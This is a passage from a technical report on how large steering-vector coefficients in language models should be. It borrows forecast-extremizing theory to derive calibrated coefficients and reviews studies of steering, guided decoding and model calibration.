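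## How large the coefficient should be

A coefficient that moves a model's log-odds by a predictable amount can still leave the model with the wrong probability. Statisticians face the same problem when they decide how far a combined forecast should be from the starting probability.

### When experts agree

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it has two heads. Each forecaster sees one flip, which comes up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so both forecasters go from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, each flip doubles the odds, and the combined forecast should be 4/5. The individual forecasts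 are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them alone which combined forecast is right.

Writing L(p) for the log-odds of p, one rule covers both cases:

L(p) = L(p₀) + d × [average of L(pᵢ) − L(p₀)]

Here p₀ is the starting probability and pᵢ is expert i's forecast. When d is 1, the rule returns the average log-odds, which gives 2/3 for the coins. When d is 2, it gives 4/5. Statisticians call the adjustment extremizing if d is above 1 and anti-extremizing if d is below 1. For k experts with independent evidence, the right factor is k, because averaging divides their total evidence by k and multiplying by k restores it.

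The starting probability matters as much as the factor. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the starting probability, whereas many earlier methods moved it away from 50%. Their example is Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence both give a 30% chance of rain. Each one's evidence multiplies the odds by 3.9, so the combined forecast should be 62%. Doubling the distance from 50% in log-odds would instead lower the forecast to 16%.

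The pieces of evidence also have to be independent given the outcome being predicted. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) considers a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After seeing one head, someone should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads, and after seeing two, 3/4. That is less than the 4/5 in the basket example and corresponds to a factor of 1.58, because the flips are independent given the coin's bias but not given the result of the next flip.

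Even when two forecasters' observations are completely independent, their forecasts and the base rate don't determine the right combined probability. Satopää and colleagues show this with four equally likely situations, A to D. One forecaster learns whether the situation is A or B, and the other learns whether it is A or C. Suppose an event has a probability of 80% in A, 60% in B and C, and 40% in D, so the base rate is 60%. If the situation is A, both forecasters say 70%, and the right combined probability is 80%. If the event's probability were instead 60% in A, 80% in B and C, and 20% in D, the forecasts and the base rate would be the same, but the right combined probability would be 60%.

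### How far to extremize

Averages of calibrated forecasts tend to be underconfident. Lichtendahl and colleagues quote a 2014 explanation by Baron and colleagues: if every forecaster says 60% based on different information, someone who knew all of it would have "a right to much higher confidence." With ten forecasters, independent evidence and a starting probability of 50%, that person should be 98% confident. Satopää and colleagues cite work by Mellers and colleagues in which extremizing improved forecasts of international events.

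Shared information weakens the case for extremizing and can reverse it. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, and each sees the outcomes of two loans. One sees two defaults and estimates 75%, and the other sees one default and estimates 50%. If they saw four different loans, three of the four borrowers defaulted, and the right forecast is 67%. If one of the defaults was on a loan that both experts saw, there were only two defaults in three loans, and the right forecast is 60%. The rule above needs a factor of 1.26 to give 67% and a factor of 0.74 to give 60%.

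Lichtendahl and colleagues also derive weights for k interchangeable experts whose information has a correlation of ρ. After a suitable transformation, each expert's forecast gets a weight of

1 / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and the starting probability gets whatever weight is needed to make the total one. Two uncorrelated experts each get a weight of 1, which leaves −1 for the starting probability. At a correlation of 0.75, each expert gets 0.57 and the starting probability only −0.14. The transformation isn't exactly the log-odds, and it can produce some anti-extremizing even when the experts share nothing.

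They tested the approach on about a million Fannie Mae mortgages from 2007, 8.5% of which ended in default, and on 73,000 used cars, 12.3% of which were defective. The new ensembles predicted more accurately than existing methods of combining forecasts. The experts were three machine learning models trained on the same data. Such models often pick up the same patterns, so treating them as independent would be a serious mistake. The same worry applies to steering, because the steering vector and the prompt's prediction both come from the same model.

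A forecaster who doesn't know how much the evidence overlaps can choose a compromise. Neyman and Roughgarden derive a factor with a guarantee that holds in the worst case:

d = k × [√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2] / (k² − k − 1)

The factor is 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. It stays well below the number of experts because a large factor would do badly if they had all seen the same information. With two experts, a factor of 1.29 guarantees at least 76% of the improvement over the starting estimate that someone with both experts' information could achieve, and no other method that uses only the two forecasts and the starting estimate can guarantee more. Plain averaging guarantees 71%, and trusting one expert at random guarantees 50%.

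The guarantee measures error by squared distance and assumes that the forecaster knows the starting estimate. It also requires the experts' information to have diminishing returns, in a sense that Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes. This rules out cases like two experts who each see one random bit and are asked whether the bits differ. Together they would know the answer, but each would say 50% whatever they saw, so no rule could recover the answer from their forecasts.

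The formula also applies to the forecasts themselves, not their log-odds. For two experts who both say 2/3, it gives 71.5%, which is between the answers for shared and independent evidence. Applying the same factor to the log-odds gives 71.0%, but the theorem doesn't cover that. Steering adds to log-odds, so 1.73 is at most a hint that moderate factors are safer than large ones.

### The calibrated coefficient

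The same reasoning leads to a calibrated coefficient for steering, which this report derives here. At the output layer, a difference-of-means vector adds

m × [L(positive) − L(negative)]

to the log-odds between two possible outputs, where L(positive) and L(negative) are the average log-odds after the prompts used to build the vector. Suppose that the positive prompt's evidence is independent, given the output, of the evidence in the context, which is the prompt that the model is answering. As with forecasters who share a prior, the right amount to add is then L(positive) − L(baseline), where the baseline is the probability before any evidence. If the negative prompt is neutral, L(negative) equals L(baseline), so the calibrated coefficient is exactly 1.

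In other cases, the calibrated coefficient is the number of nats that the vector should add divided by the number that it adds at a coefficient of 1. The table shows this for a baseline of 50%, a context that gives an output 70% and a positive prompt that gives it 80%:

| How the evidence is related | After the negative prompt | Correct probability | Probability at a coefficient of 1 | Calibrated coefficient |
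|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| The positive prompt's evidence includes the context's | 50% | 80% | 90% | 0.39 |
| The context's evidence includes the positive prompt's | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0 |
| Independent | 20% | 90% | 97% | 0.50 |
| The positive prompt's evidence includes the context's | 20% | 80% | 97% | 0.19 |

If the context and the positive prompt provide independent evidence, the context's odds of 7 to 3 (70%) and the prompt's likelihood ratio of 4 combine to give odds of 28 to 3, or 90%. If the prompt repeats everything in the context and adds something new, the correct probability is the 80% that the prompt gives alone. The vector should then add only the 0.54 nats that separate 70% from 80%, which is 39% of its 1.39 nats.

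Subtracting a prompt for the opposite concept, as in "Love" minus "Hate", adds another 1.39 nats, which doubles the step. Subtracting a mildly negative prompt overshoots less. If that prompt gave the output a 40% probability, the calibrated coefficient for independent evidence would be 0.77.

In the Gaussian model of a hidden layer, a coefficient of 1 also adds twice the evidence in a typical example of the concept, so the calibrated coefficient is again 0.5. This assumes that the contrasting examples are as far below the baseline as the concept's examples are above it, and that the later layers use the activation as an ideal observer would.

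Independence given the output is hard to satisfy. Two prompts may each carry separate evidence about a text's topic, which then influences the next word. This case is more like the coin of unknown bias than the basket of two coins. Suppose the context and the positive prompt each act like one flip of that coin, raising a word's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. The correct probability given both would be 3/4, and the calibrated coefficient would be 0.58 even with a neutral negative prompt.

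Partial overlap causes a problem that no single coefficient can solve. Suppose that the context and the positive prompt are equally informative Gaussian measurements, and that their errors have a correlation of r. The correct total is then the sum of their log-likelihood ratios divided by 1 + r. This reduces the weight of both pieces of evidence, whereas steering always leaves the context at full weight. With a correlation of 0.5, a baseline of 50%, a neutral negative prompt and a positive prompt at 80%, the calibrated coefficient depends on the context:

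| Context alone | Correct probability with both | Calibrated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.67 |
| 70% | 82% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.14 |

Using a coefficient of 0.67 in every context would raise the 90% context to 96%, which is too high, and the 30% context to 52%, which is too low. A vector that shifts every prompt by the same number of nats can therefore be miscalibrated on most of them. A constant shift is right for every prompt only if the vector's evidence is independent of the evidence in the context.

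The coefficient also determines how many observations the vector stands for. Suppose ten positive prompts each contain an independent observation about the text at hand, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they justify a shift of 6.9 nats, but their average supplies only 0.69, so the calibrated coefficient is 10. If all ten repeat the same observation, the calibrated coefficient is 1. This is equivalent to the choice between d = k and d = 1. In practice, the prompts in a steering dataset usually have nothing to do with the text the model is processing, so strictly they justify no shift. The same is true of a "user is French" vector that a researcher adds for every user.

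Researchers usually choose coefficients by other standards. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, looked for the layer and coefficient that produced the strongest trait while a judge model still rated the text's coherence at 75 or more out of 100. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, tuned their baseline methods by finding the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent. Text becomes incoherent when the activations are too far from normal, which need not depend on how much evidence the vector represents. Coefficients chosen this way are reasonable for controlling style, but there is no reason to expect them to produce calibrated probabilities.

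### Several vectors at once

Adding the same vector twice is the same as doubling its coefficient. If one copy has a likelihood ratio of 4, it raises a 50% belief to 80%. Two copies multiply the odds by 16 and raise the belief to 94%. The second copy adds no new evidence, so the belief should have stayed at 80%.

Naive Bayes classifiers routinely count the same evidence twice. One that sorts email might add up the log-likelihood ratios of all the words in a message, as if the words were independent. But "Hong" and "Kong" nearly always appear together, so the classifier treats one clue as two. It often still picks the right category, because double counting can exaggerate the log-odds without changing their sign, but its probabilities are too extreme.

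Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has it. One positive result raises a patient's probability of having the disease to about 1%. If false positives on different tests tend to occur together, treating the tests as independent raises the probability too far. Five positive results would give 99% if the tests were independent, but only 1% if they all repeated the same result. Neyman also notes that tests can complement each other, for instance by detecting different subtypes of the disease.

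If k equally strong vectors favor the same concept and their evidence has a correlation of r, the Gaussian calculation implies that a researcher should divide each vector's coefficient by 1 + (k − 1)r. Four independent vectors keep their full coefficients, four with a correlation of 0.5 keep 40% of them, and four copies of one vector keep 25%.

Vectors for compatible concepts can still interfere with each other if they aren't perpendicular. Ghasemi and colleagues measured the cosines between vectors for conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 means that they are perpendicular, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. The cosine was 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic" and −0.45 for "concise" and "expert". Suppose that each vector is meant to add 2 nats to its own tone, and that the vectors have equal lengths and match the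 directions the model uses to read the tones. Adding the casual and empathetic vectors together would then give each of those tones 2.9 nats, while adding the concise and expert vectors together would give each of those only 1.1. If every tone started at a probability of 50%, the intended 2 nats would raise it to 88%, but the casual and empathetic tones would reach 95% and the concise and expert tones only 75%.

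Steering vectors also differ in length, which makes it harder to choose a coefficient. Ghasemi and colleagues found that, for a set of personality traits, the longest vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest, and which trait had the longest vector depended on the layer. With equal coefficients, the trait with the longest vector would dominate.

Experiments with plain addition have mostly gone badly. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues measured the improvement in each target tone on a ten-point scale and combined the results into a score that is negative if any tone fails to improve. The score fell from +2.52 with one tone to +0.44 with two and −0.13 with three. Their own method, which rotates the activation within a space that covers all the tones, scored +2.76, +0.81 and +0.02. Rotation avoids some of the interference, but its score fell about as steeply, so the conflict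 may lie partly in the tones themselves, since it's hard to write a reply that is both concise and expert.

Subbiah and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward writing preferences such as rhyme, slang and rhetorical questions. They made 36 vectors and compared five ways of combining two of them. A judge model scored both the traits and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100:

| Method | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
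|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each vector at a different layer | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of the scaled vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

The changes are relative to steering with one vector at a time. Averaging two vectors halves the contribution of each, so the averaging methods should lose some of the effect. The methods in the first two rows keep the original coefficients and only remove any overlap between the vectors, yet the trait scores still fell by 16 to 29 points.

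This is a problem for the simplest evidence account, which predicts that two vectors with no overlap will each have their full effect. Normalization explains a little of the loss. If the original activation and both vectors are perpendicular and equally long, adding the second vector reduces the first one's share of the rescaled activation by 18%. A more important cause may be that Subbiah and colleagues had already raised each coefficient close to the point where the text loses coherence. Adding both vectors could easily push the text past that point, and garbled text is unlikely to score well for rhyme or sarcasm.

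With four vectors, most of the methods produced no detectable expression of the traits. When Subbiah and colleagues steered with an average of unit vectors, the output became more coherent as they added traits, possibly because the average became shorter. The average of four perpendicular unit vectors has a length of one half, and it moves the activations a quarter as far along each trait's vector as that vector would alone. Under the evidence account, a researcher should add vectors for unrelated concepts, not average them, so the account would predict that the effects of these methods fade as traits are added.

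Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They tested three attributes, including the reply's language and conciseness, on four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They first found the best layer and coefficient for each attribute alone, then added each vector at its own layer. Pairs of vectors usually produced both effects at once, and combinations of three sometimes worked. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, but combinations became less reliable as the cosine between them rose, as it did for language and conciseness in later layers.

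The evidence account predicts the link with the cosine, but three attributes are too few to establish it. Using separate layers does not explain the success either, since it produced incoherent text for Subbiah and colleagues. The results may differ because Subbiah and colleagues considered only layers 16 and 20, while Kang and colleagues steered language in early layers and other attributes in middle ones. Language and length may also compete less than two styles that both affect word choice.

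Combining more directions can even weaken an effect on a single behavior. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) steers models with features, which are directions that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations. Some single features worked better than all the selected features together. The paper attributes this to redundancy and to interactions between features that the selection method ignored. If steering simply adds evidence, redundancy alone should make the combined shift too large. The weaker effect suggests that some features opposed others, or that adding them all moved the activations outside the range that later layers can handle.

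None of these experiments tests double counting directly, because judges' ratings of style don't show whether a probability is too high. A better test would use questions with known answers. A researcher could build two vectors from the same information and another two from independent sources, add each pair, and compare the model's probabilities with how often it is right. If the model only adds log-odds, equally strong pairs will produce the same probabilities, which will be justified for the pair from independent sources but too high for the pair built from the same information.

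### Guided decoding

Some methods apply the same formula to the logits without changing any activations. In classifier-free guidance, a program runs a model both with and without an instruction and combines the two sets of logits:

z = z(without) + w × [z(with) − z(without)]

A weight w of 1 gives the model's ordinary response to the instruction, and users typically choose a value above 1. Contrastive decoding uses a similar formula to exaggerate the difference between a strong model and a weak one. A common version weights the strong model by 1 + β and the weak model by −β.

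The guidance formula can also be written as

z = z(with) + (w − 1) × [z(with) − z(without)]

which is steering at the output with a coefficient of w − 1. The context already includes the instruction, so the vector repeats evidence that the model has used. This corresponds to the case in the earlier table where the calibrated coefficient is 0, which means a guidance weight of 1. If an instruction raises an output from 50% to 80%, a weight of 1.5 raises it to 89% and a weight of 3 to 98%.

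A weight above 1 also reduces variety. Suppose that three continuations are equally likely without an instruction and have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% with it:

| Weight | Most likely | Second | Third | Effective number of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% | 1.5 |

The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which equals the number of continuations when all are equally likely. In image generators, where classifier-free guidance began, higher weights generally make pictures match the prompt more closely but also more alike. Users often accept this because they want one good picture, and a method that exaggerates the most typical features of a request can provide it. They would notice the miscalibration only if they compared many outputs with the range of things the prompt could reasonably mean.

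Guidance could improve calibration if a model gave its instructions too little weight. Imran and colleagues found a slope of 0.46 for Llama-3.1-8B's updates, which a weight of about 2.2 would correct, or a smaller weight if noise lowered the slope. Similarly, extremizing improves forecasts that are too cautious and makes other forecasts worse.

### Conditions and predictions

The table gives the evidence account's predictions for outputs that can be right or wrong. Except where noted, the negative prompt is neutral and the evidence from the vector is independent of the evidence from the context.

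| Condition | Calibrated coefficient | Prediction at a coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | 1 | Calibrated |
| Negative prompt expresses the opposite, equally strongly | 0.5 | Overconfident |
| Vector partly repeats evidence that favors the concept in the context | Below 1 | Overconfident |
| Vector only repeats the context, as in guided decoding | 0 | Overconfident |
| Two copies of one vector | 0.5 each | Overconfident |
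| Two vectors for different concepts that partly cancel | Above 1 each | Underconfident |
| Vector averages k independent observations about the text | k | Underconfident |
| Vector chosen without regard to the facts | 0 | Overconfident |

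## Whether steered models are calibrated

Steering studies measure confidence in three ways. Some record the probability a model assigns to an answer token, such as "B" in a multiple-choice test. Others prompt the model for a numerical confidence rating. A third group samples many replies and counts how often a concept appears.

The evidence account most directly predicts changes in answer tokens, because steering changes their log-odds. It also predicts how often a steered model will express a concept, since a model that samples from its probabilities will do so about as often as they imply. But a steered persona has no correct frequency to check calibration against. The account predicts least about stated confidence, because a vector that adds 1 nat to the log-odds of writing "80" instead of "60" doesn't add 1 nat to the log-odds that the answer is right.

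Answer-token probability and stated confidence can differ a good deal. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions, rate their confidence and later decide whether to show each answer to a user. In models that didn't reason in writing, a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one in 62–80% of comparisons, depending on the model and test. For stated confidence, the range was 51–68%. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. Steering could therefore calibrate a model's stated confidence while leaving its answer probabilities miscalibrated.

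*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) counted wrong answers among 60 replies at each of five steering coefficients. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of wrong answers was 55%, 78%, 53%, 80% and 80% as the coefficient rose from −2 to 2. If each unit of the coefficient added a fixed number of nats of evidence, the share would move steadily in one direction. But a coefficient of 1 moved the activations by their own average length, which may be too far for any simple rule to hold. With 60 replies, each percentage also has a standard error of about 6 points, so measuring these frequencies precisely would require larger samples.

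### Lowering stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) asked small Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. On NQOpen, a set of questions from Google searches, Qwen2.5-3B answered about one in five questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 76%.

To build a vector, they took wrong answers that the model had rated highly and replaced each with the correct answer. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence and averaged the change in activations. While the model rated its answers, they subtracted a multiple of this average at ten attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The table shows the expected calibration error:

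| Coefficient | Qwen, PopQA | Llama, PopQA | Qwen, NQOpen | Llama, NQOpen | Qwen, MMLU | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

In most columns, the error is lowest at a moderate coefficient, then levels off or rises. The evidence account predicts an optimum, but so would almost any other account. Lowering a stated confidence of 76% to 20% takes a shift of about 2.5 nats, so a smaller shift leaves the model overconfident and a larger one makes it underconfident.

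The differences between datasets are more informative and fit the account less well. Llama's error was much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, than on PopQA, so a smaller shift should have been enough on MMLU. Yet its MMLU error was still falling at a coefficient of 0.8. The vector may have had a weaker effect on MMLU, but that would mean the same coefficient corresponds to different numbers of nats on different tasks.

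A model can also have a low calibration error without giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared error of the stated confidence, measures both properties. For Llama on PopQA, the calibration error was lowest at 0.6, but the Brier score was better at 0.5 (0.146 against 0.161, where lower is better). For Qwen on NQOpen, the best Brier score was 0.159, and stating 20% confidence for every question would have scored about 0.16.

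A control experiment helps explain this. Replacing Qwen's wrong answers with correct ones lowered the logits of high-confidence numbers relative to low-confidence ones by an average of 8.5. Using unrelated phrases of similar length instead lowered them by 8.7. The vector seems to reflect whether the model gave the answer itself and to carry little evidence about whether the answer is true. Subtracting it is more like correcting a prior that was too high than adding evidence about the answer.

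Simple corrections to a model's stated confidence can also improve calibration. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to accuracy, using questions with known answers. In the four combinations that Zhao and colleagues compared, it left calibration errors of 0.01 to 0.04, against 0.02 to 0.10 for the best steering. They present steering as evidence about where overconfidence arises in the model, and don't claim that it is the better calibration method.

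### Choosing a coefficient for each question

A single steering coefficient can correct a model's average confidence, but it can't lower confidence on hard questions while raising it on easy ones. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, therefore chose a coefficient for each question. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict how often the model would answer correctly. They then measured the model's average stated confidence at coefficients from −2 to 2. For each new question, they used the coefficient whose average stated confidence matched the probe's estimate.

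On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, steering with vectors reduced the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper describes the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but these figures give factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4. Steering with vectors also did better than *SteerConf* (2025), a method that uses prompts ranging from very cautious to very confident. In Llama, SteerConf's error was 0.463, which is worse than with no steering.

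Miao and Ungar argue that no single coefficient can calibrate every question. But their main comparison leaves out the best single coefficient, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing a coefficient for each question.

The evidence account also implies that the coefficient should vary, because the right shift is the target log-odds minus the model's current log-odds. Miao and Ungar's method uses only the target. Suppose the average question starts at a stated confidence of 60% and the probe's estimate is 30%. The method then uses a coefficient that lowers the log-odds by 1.25 nats. If a particular question starts at 80%, the same shift lowers it only to 53%. If steering shifts stated confidence by a constant number of nats, accounting for each question's starting confidence should therefore improve the method.

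The probe supplies all the information about which answers are likely to be right. The steering vector only makes the model state the probe's estimate, which a program could display directly. The good calibration therefore suggests that the probe works and that steering can control stated confidence, but it doesn't test whether the model treats the vector as evidence.

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, also use a probe, but to improve the answers themselves. Their method, MERA, predicts the model's error from its activations. If the predicted error is above a threshold, MERA makes the smallest change to the activation that lowers the prediction to the threshold. Otherwise it leaves the activation alone. With a logistic probe and a threshold of 30%, MERA lowers the probe's log-odds of error by 2.23 nats when the predicted error is 80%, by 0.44 nats when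 it is 40%, and not at all when it is 20%. This is a one-sided version of clamping, so the coefficient depends on what the model has already taken from the prompt.

Steering could lower the probe's reading without improving the answer. MERA therefore tests candidate thresholds on a separate set of questions with known answers, and steers only if accuracy improves by more than chance could plausibly explain. With ten thresholds, 1,000 questions and the paper's 1% error allowance, the required gain is about 6.2 percentage points.

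Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It achieved up to 87% of the possible improvement in accuracy on spam detection, but mostly made no difference on two groups of MMLU questions. They use "calibrating" to mean choosing the threshold, and they report accuracy, so the results don't show whether the steered probabilities matched how often the answers were correct.

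Other methods vary the coefficient for reasons unrelated to the truth of an answer. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the strongest steering that keeps each activation within the range found on prompts that show the target behavior. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses the largest coefficient that keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions below a limit.

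A divergence limit allows larger shifts in log-odds for less likely outcomes. For a choice between two outcomes, a limit of 0.223 nats would let steering raise a probability from 50% to 80%, a shift of 1.39 nats, or from 1% to about 23%, a shift of 3.4 nats, without requiring stronger evidence for the larger shift.

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) instead moves activations to increase a score of the model's own confidence. Under the evidence account, this counts what the model already believes a second time, as guided decoding does, so the calibrated steering coefficient is 0. The paper reports more reliable outputs, which is compatible with this prediction because steering could help a model reach the right answer more often and still make it overconfident in that answer.

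### Correcting answer probabilities

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, improved the calibration of answer-token probabilities directly. They call the method steering, but it adds no vector to the activations. A small neural network takes the activations for each answer option and predicts the residual, which is 1 minus the option's probability if the option is correct and 0 minus its probability if it isn't. CORAL then centers these predictions across the options, multiplies them by a factor γ, adds them to the options' probabilities, and rescales the results to sum to one.

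For example, if a model assigns 90% to options that are right only 70% of the time, the ideal prediction is −0.2. The correction depends on the probability the model already assigned, as it should under the evidence account, but it adds percentage points rather than nats. A multiplier of 1 worked best, as expected if the network predicted residuals of about the right size.

CORAL raised accuracy by 10% and cut calibration error by 50%, in relative terms, on average across three 7-billion-parameter models. A large improvement in one didn't always come with a large improvement in the other. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2% and calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.033. On RACE, a reading test, the same model's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 74.9%, while its calibration error barely changed (0.032 to 0.031).

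### Ordinary steering

CORAL and the methods that adjust stated confidence use questions with known answers to improve calibration. Their success doesn't show that ordinary steering toward a persona, a topic or greater truthfulness preserves calibration, and few studies have measured this directly. For example, *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) covers 135 persona traits and records how much steering changes the probability of the answer that fits the trait, which measures control over the answer rather than calibration.

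In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a steering vector from 25 questions the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest steering toward high confidence, a fall of about 3.3 nats in the log-odds of abstaining.

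High-confidence steering also raised the probabilities of the real answers, but accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. This is roughly what the evidence account predicts for a vector that adds confidence without information. But this drop doesn't measure calibration, because the steered model also answered questions it would otherwise have skipped. If accuracy on the original questions stayed the same, the model got about 51% of the additional ones right, which would mean many of its abstentions had been unnecessary.

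The CORAL paper contains what looks like a direct test. It includes results for the method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which adds fixed difference-of-means vectors to selected attention heads to make a model more truthful. The table compares calibration errors without steering and with it:

| Test | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B | Steered error divided by unsteered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
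| ARC-Challenge | 0.086 → 0.260 | 0.048 → 0.147 | 0.062 → 0.188 | 3.03 in every model |
| HellaSwag | 0.329 → 0.122 | 0.285 → 0.106 | 0.295 → 0.109 | 0.37 in every model |
| OpenBookQA | 0.114 → 0.114 | 0.176 → 0.176 | 0.171 → 0.171 | 1.00 in every model |
| Math-MC | 0.202 → 0.759 | 0.051 → 0.193 | 0.131 → 0.494 | 3.77 in every model |

These results are too doubtful to count for or against the evidence account until someone repeats the measurements. If correct, they would mean that a fixed truthfulness vector more than triples the error on some tests and reduces it on others. But the three models were measured separately, so they would be very unlikely to give the same ratio as one another on each test. Mistral's error of 0.76 on Math-MC is also implausible. The steered model was right 28% of the time, so its error would be 0.72 if it were certain of every answer, and could reach 0.76 only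 if it were less sure when it was right.

### The missing experiment

A direct test needs a task with known frequencies and a vector that carries a known amount of evidence. Suppose a computer picks one of two coins at random. Coin A lands heads 75% of the time and coin B 25%. The model sees three flips and gives the probability that the coin is A, while the computer hides a fourth flip. A head multiplies the odds of A by 3 and a tail divides them by 3, so the hidden flip would shift the log-odds by 1.10 nats toward A or B.

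A researcher could build a vector from prompts with and without an extra head, then add it when the hidden flip is heads and subtract it when the flip is tails. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, this one would depend on the facts. The table gives this report's calculations for a model that weighs the visible flips correctly and responds to steering exactly as the evidence account predicts:

| Size of the shift (nats) | Expected calibration error | Average logarithmic score |
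|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 0.55 | 0.06 | −0.34 |
| 1.10 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 2.20 | 0.06 | −0.37 |
| 3.30 | 0.12 | −0.52 |

The model is calibrated both with a shift of 1.10 nats and with no steering, but its forecasts are less informative without steering. A reliability curve plots how often the coin is A against the probability the model gave. Researchers should report the logarithmic score as well as this curve, because only the score shows that 1.10 nats is the best shift.

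Two variations would test the account's other predictions. In one, the vector would always favor coin A by 1.10 nats, as an ordinary steering vector would, and the calibration error should rise from 0 to 0.13. In the other, the vector would repeat one of the visible flips, so the best coefficient should be 0.

Real models wouldn't be perfectly calibrated before steering. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models often became too confident after seeing coin flips, and Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the errors in their coin experiments to biased starting beliefs. Researchers could swap the coins' labels between trials to cancel a model's preference for one label, and use separate trials to correct the unsteered probabilities before adding a vector. They would also need to check individual prompts, since *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025)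 reports that steering moved 29–43% of samples in the wrong direction.

Generating the trials would take little compute. Measuring a frequency near 75% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 470 trials for each point on the reliability curve.

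## Whether every prompt is shifted by the same amount

A researcher can test the constant shift on a single prompt by asking a two-answer question, measuring the log-odds between the answers (the difference between their logits) at several coefficients, and fitting a straight line. The slope is the number of nats that each unit of the coefficient adds to the log-odds on that prompt. The evidence account predicts the same slope for every prompt.

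Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first large test of this kind and called the slope *steerability*. They used seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. A prompt whose log-odds rise steadily from −2 to 1 over that range has a steerability of 1. A slope near zero is harder to interpret, because steering may have had no effect or may have lowered the log-odds with both positive and negative coefficients.

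### How much the slopes vary

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets, mostly machine-written questions about a model's personality, opinions and goals. Each question had two answers, and the one that expressed the trait was randomly labeled A or B. They built one difference-of-means vector per dataset and tested it on separate questions. Their two main models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

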